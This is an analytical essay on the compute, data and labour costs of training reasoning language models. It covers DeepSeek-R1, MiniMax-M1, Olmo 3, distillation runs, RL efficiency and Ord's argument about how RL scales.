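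By contrast, in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, OpenAI's forecast spending on acquiring training data falls from $500 million to $200 million a year by the end of the decade. This forecast may cover only text and other existing data, with experts and environments counted elsewhere. If so, the two reports are compatible, and OpenAI expects to spend less on existing data and more on data that people make to order.

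Costs also depend on the subject. Mathematics problems with checkable answers need no simulated software and are fairly cheap to produce, so a developer can train a model to reason about mathematics without paying many people. Tasks in office software take much more work to build. Developers can also use computing in place of people by having one model grade another's answers or write its training examples, as DeepSeek did for much of R1's fine-tuning data.

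Reasoning training has therefore increased spending on people without reducing spending on chips. Pretraining also relied on human work, but most of the people who wrote the text did so for other reasons, and the developer paid them nothing. RL tasks have to be built for training, so the developer pays for that labour.

### Dividing shared costs between models

Most spending on data is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many models use the data. Only a few costs belong to a single model, such as a fee for experts to grade its answers. To calculate each model's full cost, an accountant has to choose how to divide the shared costs among the models.

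| Cost | What it serves | A reasonable way to divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Text licence | All models trained while it lasts | By year, then by each model's share of the tokens |
| Settlement | Past copying | Charge it to the company, or to the models that used the text |
| Expert answers | Often several versions of a model | Equally among the models trained on them |
| Simulated software | Many tasks and models | Over the training runs in its expected life |
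| RL tasks | Models that still fail some of the time | Over the runs before the tasks become too easy |
| Grading one model's answers | That model | In full to that model |

Suppose a developer buys a $300,000 copy of a workplace application and 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each, for a total of $1.3 million. If five models train on everything, each model's share is $260,000. But tasks become less useful as models improve, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once a model solves it about 70% of the time. If the tasks are useful for only two models and the application for five, the share for each of the first two models rises to $560,000.

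The developer could also charge the full $1.3 million to the first model, on the grounds that it would not have bought the data without that model. The later models would then get the data for free. Zero is the correct marginal cost for those later models, but it would mislead as an estimate of what a newcomer would pay, since a newcomer has no environments to reuse.

The developer's published accounts could show the whole $1.3 million in one quarter, even though the company keeps using the data for another year.

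## What developers report about the cost of adding reasoning

DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 covers only computing time, which the company priced at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, as it did for V3. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 17 September 2025) lists the GPU-hours behind the figure.

| Work | Running time | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
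|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 198 hours on 512 chips | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | Not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | About 80 hours on 512 chips | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek spent more than two-thirds of the money on the experimental R1-Zero. Its answers were often hard to read and mixed languages, but DeepSeek cleaned some of them up and used them as the first fine-tuning examples for R1. R1-Zero was therefore part of R1's training as well as an experiment. If it is counted only as research, R1's reasoning stage cost $92,000.

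The 41,000 GPU-hours for R1 include two rounds of SFT and two of RL, and RL must have taken nearly all of that time. The main SFT round used 800,000 examples averaging about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens. At V3's pretraining speed, training on them two or three times would take only about 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours.

Some news coverage got these figures wrong. DeepSeek writes the size of its cluster as "64*8", meaning 64 servers with eight chips each, but some reports misread this as 648 chips. With 648 chips, the same running times would come to 185,000 GPU-hours and $370,000. A Reuters story published by CTV News as *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* has the right number of chips but gives the total training time as 80 hours. That accounts for only $82,000, because it leaves out the time spent on R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data.

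### What the 5% ratio leaves out

R1's 147,000 GPU-hours equal 5.3% of the 2.788 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, likewise puts R1's post-training at about 5% of overall compute. The ratio compares one final run with another, and the $294,000 excludes several kinds of spending:

- **The base model.** DeepSeek had already spent about $5.6 million on V3.
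- **Earlier trials.** DeepSeek prepared for R1 with experiments on a model of about 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips. It also tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which barely improved at competition mathematics. Two other methods, scoring each step of an answer and searching through possible answers as the Go program AlphaGo searched through moves, didn't work well enough to keep.
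- **Other models from the same project.** The cost table has no entry for the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, or for a separate RL run on a 32-billion-parameter model.
- **People.** Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style and checked the examples that a model then produced by imitating them. DeepSeek's researchers also drew salaries.
- **Questions.** The RL stages used about 80,000 questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic, and DeepSeek gives no cost for collecting them.

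Preparing the questions can cost as much as the training itself. *RLVE* (2025), a paper on RL environments, reports that another team spent about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours building DeepMath-103K, a set of 103,000 mathematics problems. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is about $392,000, more than the reported cost of R1's whole reasoning stage. DeepSeek may have spent far less on questions, since many of them came from existing exams and competitions.

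### Epoch AI's estimate before the disclosure

In January 2025, almost eight months before DeepSeek published its GPU hours, Epoch AI estimated that training R1 from V3 had cost about $1 million. This was a little over three times the cost implied by those hours, and the reason for the error is useful for judging other outside estimates of RL costs.

Epoch AI read the number of training steps, about 8,000, and the average answer length, about 4,000 tokens, from DeepSeek's charts. It guessed the number of answers per step using the settings from an earlier DeepSeek paper, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. This gave 524 million answers and about 2.1 trillion tokens. Counting eight operations per active parameter for each token, Epoch AI estimated that the first phase of RL took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, assuming the same utilisation as V3's pretraining. As a check, it calculated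 the cost of the same tokens at DeepSeek's customer prices and got between $600,000 and $2.2 million.

DeepSeek later disclosed settings that imply R1-Zero's training used only 5.3 million rollouts, about a hundredth of Epoch AI's number. With the correct number, Epoch AI's method would have given a cost of about $10,000, but the reported cost was $202,000. Each rollout therefore took about 20 times as much chip time as Epoch AI had assumed. Longer answers explain part of the difference, and the chips probably also did much less arithmetic per hour than in pretraining.

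Two large errors in Epoch AI's estimate mostly cancelled out, so its accuracy on the total was partly luck. The same method could be wrong by a factor of 20 for a model whose batch size is public. Epoch AI did warn that the number of answers was the biggest uncertainty, and it was right that V3 cost several times as much as the reasoning stage.

### Other reported reasoning stages

Few other developers have published enough to compare a reasoning stage with pretraining. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) and Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) give the chip time for RL. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives only a ratio. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) has the most complete record, which covers Olmo 3.

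| Model | What the figure counts | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Base model GPU-hours | Ratio to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Zero, fine-tuning data, SFT and RL | 147,000 | $294,000 | 2.79 million | 5.3% |
| MiniMax-M1 | RL | 258,000 | $516,000 (reported as $534,700) | Not published | Under 16% (estimate) |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | RL for scientific reasoning | 140,000 | $280,000 | 30.84 million | 0.5% |
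| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | Not published | Not published | Not published | Over 10% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Preference tuning and RL | 97,000 | $193,000 | 1.12 million | 8.6% |

The ratios vary much more than the size of the reasoning stages because they also depend on how much chip time the base model took to train. The reasoning stages of R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra used almost the same number of GPU-hours, yet their ratios differ more than tenfold. Nvidia made Ultra by shrinking Llama 3.1 405B, which took far more chip time to train than V3, R1's base model.

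Nvidia's RL also started from a model already close to R1's performance, because the company had first fine-tuned Ultra on answers from R1. The 140,000 hours exclude that fine-tuning, the work of shrinking Llama, and shorter RL runs for following instructions and general chat.

### MiniMax's extra pretraining

MiniMax ran RL on 512 H800s for three weeks and reported a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, so the company either paid slightly more than $2 per GPU-hour or rounded the time down.

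MiniMax probably spent more on training M1 before RL than on the RL itself. It started from an older model, MiniMax-Text-01, and trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens, with 70% of the text drawn from science, code, books and reasoning. M1 has 45.9 billion active parameters, so the basic formula gives 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this step. At V3's speed, it would take 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.4 million, about six times the $534,700 reported for the RL. The reported figure also excludes the fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning that MiniMax did between this step and RL.

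V3's speed may be a poor guide to M1's because the two models handle attention differently. But the RL would have cost more than the extra pretraining only if the estimate for that pretraining were more than six times too high. The 16% in the table compares the RL with the extra pretraining alone, so including the original training of MiniMax-Text-01 would lower the percentage.

Training on the 7.5 trillion tokens could count toward either the base model or the reasoning stage. It used a pretraining method, but MiniMax describes it as a foundation for RL and chose the text partly to improve reasoning. Including it would bring the cost of M1's reasoning training to about $4 million.

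MiniMax's methods also affected the price, and a developer using older ones could have paid considerably more for the same training. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, MiniMax's new RL algorithm matched the results of an earlier one, DAPO, in half the training steps. M1's attention design needs about a quarter as much arithmetic as R1's to write a 100,000-token answer.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 and a small run from 2026

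DeepSeek reported that the post-training budget for V3.2, released in December 2025, was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that percentage refers to V3's original pretraining, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours and cost over $530,000, nearly twice as much as R1's reasoning stage. The budget covers all post-training, including training in tool use, so reasoning alone may account for less.

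A year earlier, DeepSeek had reported 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training for V3, or 0.2% of pretraining. That figure left out the specialist models that generated V3's training examples, so the true increase was smaller than these percentages suggest. It was probably still large, because V3.2's minimum is almost twice R1's total.

Adding a narrower skill to a small model can be far cheaper. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training a model to research questions and write reports for about $1,700, including $180 for answers from commercial models. Nearly all the computing was for RL, which took 750 GPU-hours on A100s, compared with three GPU-hours for SFT. The team compares the total with over $30,000 for a similar research model, DR Tulu, and attributes most of the saving to more detailed grading, which let it stop after 140 RL steps instead of 1,900.

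### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 shows how much the ratio depends on which step is counted as the start of reasoning training. Ai2 trained a base model, fine-tuned it on reasoning examples, and then made two versions: Think, which reasons at length, and Instruct, which answers directly. Morrison and colleagues count the fine-tuning as part of the shared base because it also made Instruct better at mathematics and code.

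For the 32-billion-parameter model, the shared base took 1,120,912 GPU-hours, and Think's preference tuning and RL took 96,561, or 8.6% as many. The final pretraining run accounts for about 1.05 million of the base hours. Judging by the calendar that Ettinger and colleagues published, midtraining and context extension took about 61,000 more, which leaves roughly 10,000 for fine-tuning on reasoning examples. Counting those 10,000 hours as reasoning training instead would raise the ratio to almost 10%. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, preference tuning and RL took only 4.1% as many hours as the base.

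Repeated trials make a bigger difference. According to the same calendar, post-training, including these trials, took nine days on 1,024 GPUs, or 221,000 GPU-hours. That is about 21% of the time the cluster spent on the base model.

The ratio also rose when Ai2 trained for longer. The extra 21 days of RL for Olmo 3.1 Think took 113,000 GPU-hours, or 10% of the shared base. Adding them to the earlier 96,561 would bring the total to 19%. For the model's whole RL stage, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a lower, rounded figure of four weeks on 200 GPUs, which is 134,000 GPU-hours or 12%.

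Generating answers, or rollouts, took up most of the time in RL. Think's rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that generated them used 87% of the energy in its preference tuning and RL. The GPUs that updated the model sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new rollouts. Idle GPUs use little electricity, but a renter pays the full rate for them. This is one reason the study's headline energy ratio isn't a cost ratio. Think needed 17 times as much post-training energy as Instruct, but about 14 times as many GPU-hours, which determine the rental bill.

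### Research makes the reasoning share larger

Morrison and colleagues also logged the experiments and failed runs behind Olmo 3. These took 6.85 million of the project's 8.34 million GPU-hours. Their share of the total rose from 41% for the earlier OLMo models to 82% once the team added reasoning and other post-training stages.

Development took 68.5% of the computing for pretraining, or about two hours of experiments for each hour of the final runs. For post-training stages, it took over 91%, or at least ten hours of experiments for each hour of the final runs.

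Counting development compute makes reasoning training larger relative to pretraining. The final post-training runs for all four Olmo 3 models, excluding the shared fine-tuning, took 118,000 GPU-hours, about 9% as many as the final pretraining runs. If development made up 91% of post-training, post-training took 1.3 million GPU-hours in total. Pretraining took about 4.1 million including research, so post-training used about a third as much compute. Some of that compute went into Instruct, but post-training's share of R&D compute can still be much larger than the 5% or 9% ratio between final runs suggests.

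None of these totals includes the synthetic data. Ai2 used 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate examples for fine-tuning and preference tuning and to filter questions for RL. Frontier's AMD chips are slower than H100s, so the hours can't be compared directly, but the energy use can. Generating the data used about 2,030 megawatt-hours, slightly more than the 1,950 used by all the final training runs, including pretraining. DeepSeek reported just 5,000 GPU-hours for the equivalent work on R1. The gap probably reflects differences both in how much each developer counted and in how they made their data.

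### Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers

The lowest published costs for training a reasoning model come from distillation. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 answers from Google's Gemini. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, made Sky-T1 from a Qwen model of the same size, using answers from another reasoning model, QwQ. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, on answers from OpenAI's o3-mini.

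| Model | Examples | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 7 (16 H100s for 26 minutes) | $14 at $2 an hour |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 152 (8 H100s for 19 hours) | $450 (reported) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4 million | 1,920 (32 H100s for 2.5 days) | $3,840 at $2 an hour |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 1,400 to 2,000 (estimate) | $2,700 to $4,100 (estimate) |

DeepSeek didn't publish chip times for its distilled models. The estimate in the last row applies the basic formula to 32 billion parameters and two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens, at V3's training speed. It is probably too low, because the same method underestimates Phi-4-reasoning, giving only about 1,100 GPU-hours. Correcting for an error of that size would still put the distilled model's cost at around $7,000 or less.

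Distillation is cheap mainly because it uses very little text. Three passes over DeepSeek's examples come to 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3. The student also doesn't have to generate text during training, because the teacher has already produced the answers. In RL, a model may have to generate many long attempts to get one good answer.

The other reason is that the base model already has much of the knowledge it needs. A thousand examples can teach it to write out its reasoning, check its work and try another approach, though not mathematics itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this the elicitation theory of post-training, and argues that the theory fits light recipes such as these better than the large RL runs behind frontier models.

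### What the price of distillation leaves out

The $14 for s1 is the marginal cost of the final training run. It excludes the cost of developing the Qwen base model and Gemini, and of selecting the training examples. Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions with answers from Gemini before choosing the best 1,000, so most of the answers they generated were not used in the final run. That run was also one of several they did to test different ways of choosing the data.

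Generating answers with an existing teacher model can be cheap. DeepSeek's $10,000 for creating fine-tuning data comes to just over one cent for each of the 800,000 examples. At the $2.20 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for R1 in January 2025, according to Epoch AI, an outsider could have bought the same amount of text, 4.3 billion tokens, for about $9,500. At the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for o1, it would have cost $259,000, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers.

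A developer with no suitable teacher would have to train one. R1 cost $294,000 on top of V3's $5.6 million, counting only final runs and fine-tuning data. The total is over 800 times the $7,000 that fine-tuning a student might cost. DeepSeek could spread this cost over six students, and R1 was also a product itself.

### Distillation against direct RL

DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model needs a teacher by training two versions of the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions. It fine-tuned the other on the 800,000 examples, without RL. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the share of problems that each solved on the first attempt.

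| Test | Direct RL | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model beat the RL-trained model on every test and almost certainly cost less. DeepSeek gives no chip time for either, but the RL run used nearly the same number of steps and rollouts as R1-Zero, which cost $202,000. A 32-billion-parameter model is easier to run than V3, so its RL run probably cost less than R1-Zero's. Even at a tenth of R1-Zero's cost, it would have cost about three times as much as the fine-tuning.

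The result depends on the methods of early 2025, and later studies disagree. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) supports DeepSeek's finding with far less data. Its team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on one R1 answer to each of 920 past AIME problems, including the roughly 15% of answers that were wrong. The resulting model beat three open models that other groups had trained from the same base with RL on tens of thousands of questions.

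One of those three, DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, averaged 93.6% in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compared with 91.4% for a version of Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1. Another RL model, trained on questions that were probably too easy, averaged only 85.1%. In the same study, RL also worked better than distillation for models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Because the same RL model can score higher or lower than a distilled model depending on the test and which distilled model is used, DeepSeek's 25-point lead on AIME isn't a reliable measure of the difference between the two methods.

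Distillation has a more consistent advantage in cost than in performance, as long as a good teacher is available. But a student trained only to imitate a teacher has trouble surpassing it. *Llama-Nemotron* reports that fine-tuning on R1's answers could bring Ultra close to R1 but not past it. Nvidia then spent the 140,000 GPU-hours on RL, and Ultra surpassed R1 on GPQA Diamond. Nvidia didn't give its smaller models the same RL training, partly because distillation had worked better for them in early trials and partly because it had limited computing.

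## What experiments show about the cost of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) takes up most of the chip time in reasoning stages such as R1's, even though the model processes far fewer tokens than in pretraining. Each token takes more chip time in RL because the chips are idle for much of each training step.

### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the system behind DeepSeek's RL runs. In each round of training, the system generates answers, scores them and updates the model. During scoring, it also runs the answers through an older copy of the model, so that training can limit how far the new version drifts from the older one. To calculate the update, the system subtracts the average score for a question from each answer's score and divides the result by the spread of the scores.

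*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed compute budget between the three parts. A larger model needs more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer answers and updates. If a second AI model does the scoring, it also uses part of the budget. Two RL runs that use the same total compute can therefore give a model very different amounts of practice.

### Why generation uses chips poorly

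In pretraining, a chip can process thousands of tokens at once because the text already exists, but in generation the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. For every token, the chip must fetch parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Generating many answers in parallel helps because each fetch then serves all of them.

This advantage shrinks as the shorter answers finish. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers in each round and used them for 16 updates, so R1-Zero's 10,400 updates took 650 rounds. The run lasted 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round. Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek served R1 to users at around 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer at the initial limit of 32,768 tokens would take 11 minutes, and one at the later limit of 65,536 would take 22. If at least one answer in every round reached the limit, waiting for the longest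 answers would have taken 143 of the 198 hours.

That estimate is probably too high, because DeepSeek used a technique that drafts several tokens ahead and checks them, which speeds up the longest answers in particular. It also scored finished answers while the model was still writing others.

Asynchronous systems go further by running generation and updating at the same time on separate chips. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues compared two such systems in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). In the older one, the model generates a large batch of answers and then trains on it in several updates. In the newer one, PipelineRL, some chips generate answers continuously and receive new parameters after every update, even in the middle of an answer. Both reached about the same final performance, but PipelineRL used much less chip time because fewer chips sat idle.

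The drawback is that an older version of the model may have written part of an answer, which makes the answer a less accurate guide to what the current version should change. PipelineRL limits this by pausing the chips that update the model if they get too many steps ahead. In tests, a limit of eight steps worked best.

Because of these losses, Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for RL (5–20% in their text, 1–10% in their appendix) than for pretraining and SFT (15–35%). At the geometric mean of each range, an operation in RL costs 2.3 times as much as one in pretraining using the text's figures, and about seven times as much using the appendix's.

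### A calculation for R1-Zero

DeepSeek's published settings make it possible to estimate which range fits R1-Zero better. The calculation needs two assumptions.

- **Answer length.** Epoch AI read an average of about 4,000 tokens from DeepSeek's chart, which covered roughly the first 8,000 steps. Answers became much longer after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit. Assuming 12,000 tokens for the remaining steps gives an overall average of 5,700. The 5.3 million rollouts then contain about 30 billion tokens.
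- **Operations per token.** Generation takes about four operations per active parameter, including attention. Training takes six, and the older copy of the model needs two to read each answer. The total is 12.

With 37 billion active parameters, the RL took 30 billion × 37 billion × 12, or about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| | R1-Zero's RL | V3's pretraining | RL as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
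| Tokens | 30 billion (estimate) | 14.8 trillion | 0.2% |
| FLOP | 1.3 × 10²² (estimate) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% |
| GPU-hours | 101,000 | 2,664,000 | 3.8% |
| FLOP per second per GPU | 3.7 × 10¹³ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 11% |

RL's share of GPU-hours was about nine times its share of FLOP. RL used about 4% of the H800's 16-bit peak, or 2% of its 8-bit peak, while V3's pretraining used 34% or 23%, respectively. At least for this early run, RL's utilisation was within the range in Denain and Wu's appendix but below the range in their main text.

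The assumed answer length affects the estimate, but not enough to change the conclusion. An average of 4,000 tokens would put RL at 0.3% of pretraining FLOP, and 10,000 would put it at about 0.7%. The run may also have been shorter than the number of steps suggests, which would make RL's share of FLOP even smaller. DeepSeek describes the run as 1.6 passes over the questions. With 32 questions per step, that implies 208,000 questions, but the company's list of RL data has only about 146,000.

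In January 2025, Epoch AI calculated that RL would cost as much as pretraining only if its utilisation were around 5%, which it considered unrealistically low. Actual utilisation was probably even lower, but RL was still cheap because DeepSeek generated far fewer answers than Epoch AI had assumed. Epoch AI's original FLOP estimate, which also appears in its *How far can reasoning models scale*, was about 45 times the one calculated here.

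A reasoning stage adds proportionally less to a model's training FLOP, the measure used in laws such as the EU's AI Act, than to its training cost. At R1-Zero's speed, R1's whole reasoning stage would have added about 0.6% to V3's FLOP, compared with about 5% to its cost.

### ScaleRL: 400,000 GPU-hours of tests

Developers can reduce the cost of RL by using better methods as well as by keeping chips busy. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods, almost three times as many as R1's reasoning stage took. They ran the study on Nvidia GB200s, which are newer and faster than DeepSeek's H800s. Even at $2 an hour, which is probably too low for a GB200, the study would have cost $800,000.

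Most of the tests trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The team kept 1,000 problems out of training and measured how often the model solved them. They first changed one design choice at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed each choice in turn, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. The last and largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

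The results followed an S-shaped curve:

Pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the chip time spent on RL, and C_mid is the amount that produces half of the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of tests, B was about 2 for ScaleRL. With that value, the model reaches 50% of the possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice as much chip time, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. The last doubling uses as much chip time as all the training before it and adds only about four percentage points of the possible gain.

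The curve distinguishes a faster method, which reaches the same result for less money, from one with a higher ceiling, which reaches results that a method with a lower ceiling can't reach at any budget.

| Choice | Main effect in the tests |
|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| MiniMax's CISPO method instead of DAPO | Raised the ceiling |
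| Larger batches | Slower at first, with a higher ceiling |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Slower at first, with a higher ceiling |
| Larger base model | Raised the ceiling |
| PipelineRL | Faster, with about the same ceiling |
| Different ways of scaling the scores | Little difference |

The difference between speed and ceiling is less clear than the table suggests. When the team removed choices one at a time from the full recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. How much a choice matters can also depend on the rest of the recipe. The 32-bit numbers made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, but they still helped a larger model.

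The larger model was Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. It outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer that already has a better base model can therefore save a lot on RL, although the base model may have cost more.

### How far ahead developers can predict

The curves can save money if they let a developer predict a long run from a short one. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000. Very small tests are less useful. The team left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most of its fits because early results were unstable. Small batches and short answers also looked better at first, so a developer relying on small tests could choose the wrong method for a large run.

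*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Neither is therefore good evidence about what a tenfold increase would bring, which is often the increase that interests developers and investors.

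*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of answers per question rises with the computing used for generation, although the pattern was less regular on hard problems. Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 answers per question when they kept the total number of answers fixed. Their batches were much smaller than the 8,192 answers in one *IsoCompute* test, and they suggested that differences might appear with larger batches.

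### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

Shen and colleagues tested how much of a fixed budget should go to RL. Testing this on large language models would be too expensive, so they trained small models to play chess. The models learned from records of human games, then from examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and finally through RL on puzzles. The team took copies of the models from different points in pretraining, spent the rest of the budget on RL and compared the results.

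The best share of compute for RL grew with the total compute budget. For a 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32% of FLOP. A formula fitted to all the runs gave about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Pretraining mattered more with a small budget because a weak model rarely finds a correct solution for RL to reinforce. More pretraining also made later RL more effective, and the same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

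RL clearly improved a model's chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt. But when models had 16 attempts, RL helped the larger ones little, and more pretraining was often a better use of computing.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about large budgets. In its mathematical model, RL's share of compute first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. RL's share is also larger when the SFT examples contain more errors. Shen and colleagues' largest budgets were around 10²¹ FLOP, about three thousand times less than V3's pretraining, so their experiments can't show whether RL's share falls for models of that size.

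Both studies divide computing, rather than money, between pretraining and RL. If RL gets 28% of the FLOP and each operation costs 2.3 times as much as in pretraining, RL takes 47% of the money. If each operation costs nine times as much, as with R1-Zero, RL would take 78%. A developer seeking the best model for a fixed budget should therefore use less RL than these FLOP shares suggest.

R1-Zero's 0.4% is still far below all of the best RL shares in the chess experiments. DeepSeek may have been able to spend much more on RL before reaching the best balance with pretraining, though chess experiments are weak evidence for a model of V3's size.

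### How much pretraining is reasoning worth?

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI measured the benefit of reasoning training by estimating how many times as much pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. The group first fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores across OpenAI's GPT models. It then used the curve to find the amount of compute that corresponded to the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the amount the ordinary model had used.

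On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, OpenAI's o1 performed as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times as much pretraining. Across several tests and models, estimates of this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models.

As a rough illustration, ten times V3's pretraining would have cost about $53 million, while R1's reasoning stage cost $294,000. Epoch AI did not make this calculation for DeepSeek, partly because V3 had already learned from an early R1-type model.

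The tenfold gain came partly from longer answers. Epoch AI separated the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could work with or without extended thinking. It attributed about half of the gain to each, or roughly a factor of three, since the two effects multiply. Reasoning training alone would still be good value, because tripling V3's pretraining would have cost about $11 million more.

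These estimates are uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and it had few models for fitting the curve. The gains also varied by subject. About 10% of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning models did best in areas such as mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers.

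### Does RL get too expensive?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that RL has been an efficient use of compute mainly because developers started with so little of it. OpenAI had published two charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. In the first, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. In the second, letting the model think for a hundred times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate in the first chart, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

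Ord found the same relationship in OpenAI's later charts, where ten times as much RL brought the same improvement as three times as much thinking. Increasing RL tenfold is cheap while RL is a small part of the training cost, but it quickly becomes expensive once RL is a larger part.

| RL cost before the increase | Effect of ten times as much RL on total training cost |
|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.09 times |
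| 10% of pretraining | 1.8 times |
| Equal to pretraining | 5.5 times |

Ord also estimates that RL would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Earlier studies suggested that a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step between GPT generations, is worth a thousandfold increase in thinking. Ord then doubles the number of zeros to convert thinking into RL, which turns a thousand into a million. He calls this an educated guess, and small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. If a hundredfold increase in pretraining were worth only a hundredfold increase in thinking, RL would have to grow 10,000-fold.

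Part of Ord's explanation is that RL gives a model little to learn from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that every token in pretraining carries information, whereas in RL the model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. But a constant disadvantage would make RL require more computing at every level without making each further improvement harder. Longer answers may better explain why further improvements get harder. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, as they roughly did for much of R1-Zero's training, a hundred times as much computing allows only ten times as many steps.

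In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replied that there is little data on RL's returns and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The first point is serious because Ord's RL curves come from one company's charts of one mathematics competition, and he acknowledges that other leading developers keep such data confidential. The experiments by Khatri, Shen and their colleagues also suggest that the return isn't fixed, because it improved with better methods and better base models.

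Ord's central point about training costs still holds despite these objections. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold is expensive whatever the exact return. His forecast that cheap growth in RL was nearly over is harder to judge. Models have kept improving since he made it in November 2025, but better pretraining, better RL methods and longer answers could each explain the improvement.

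### Why cheap training can make every answer more expensive

A developer pays for RL once but for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and that extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Ord gives an example in which answers became about 30 times as long. He estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models, but that most of their best scores required about 30 times as much computing per answer.

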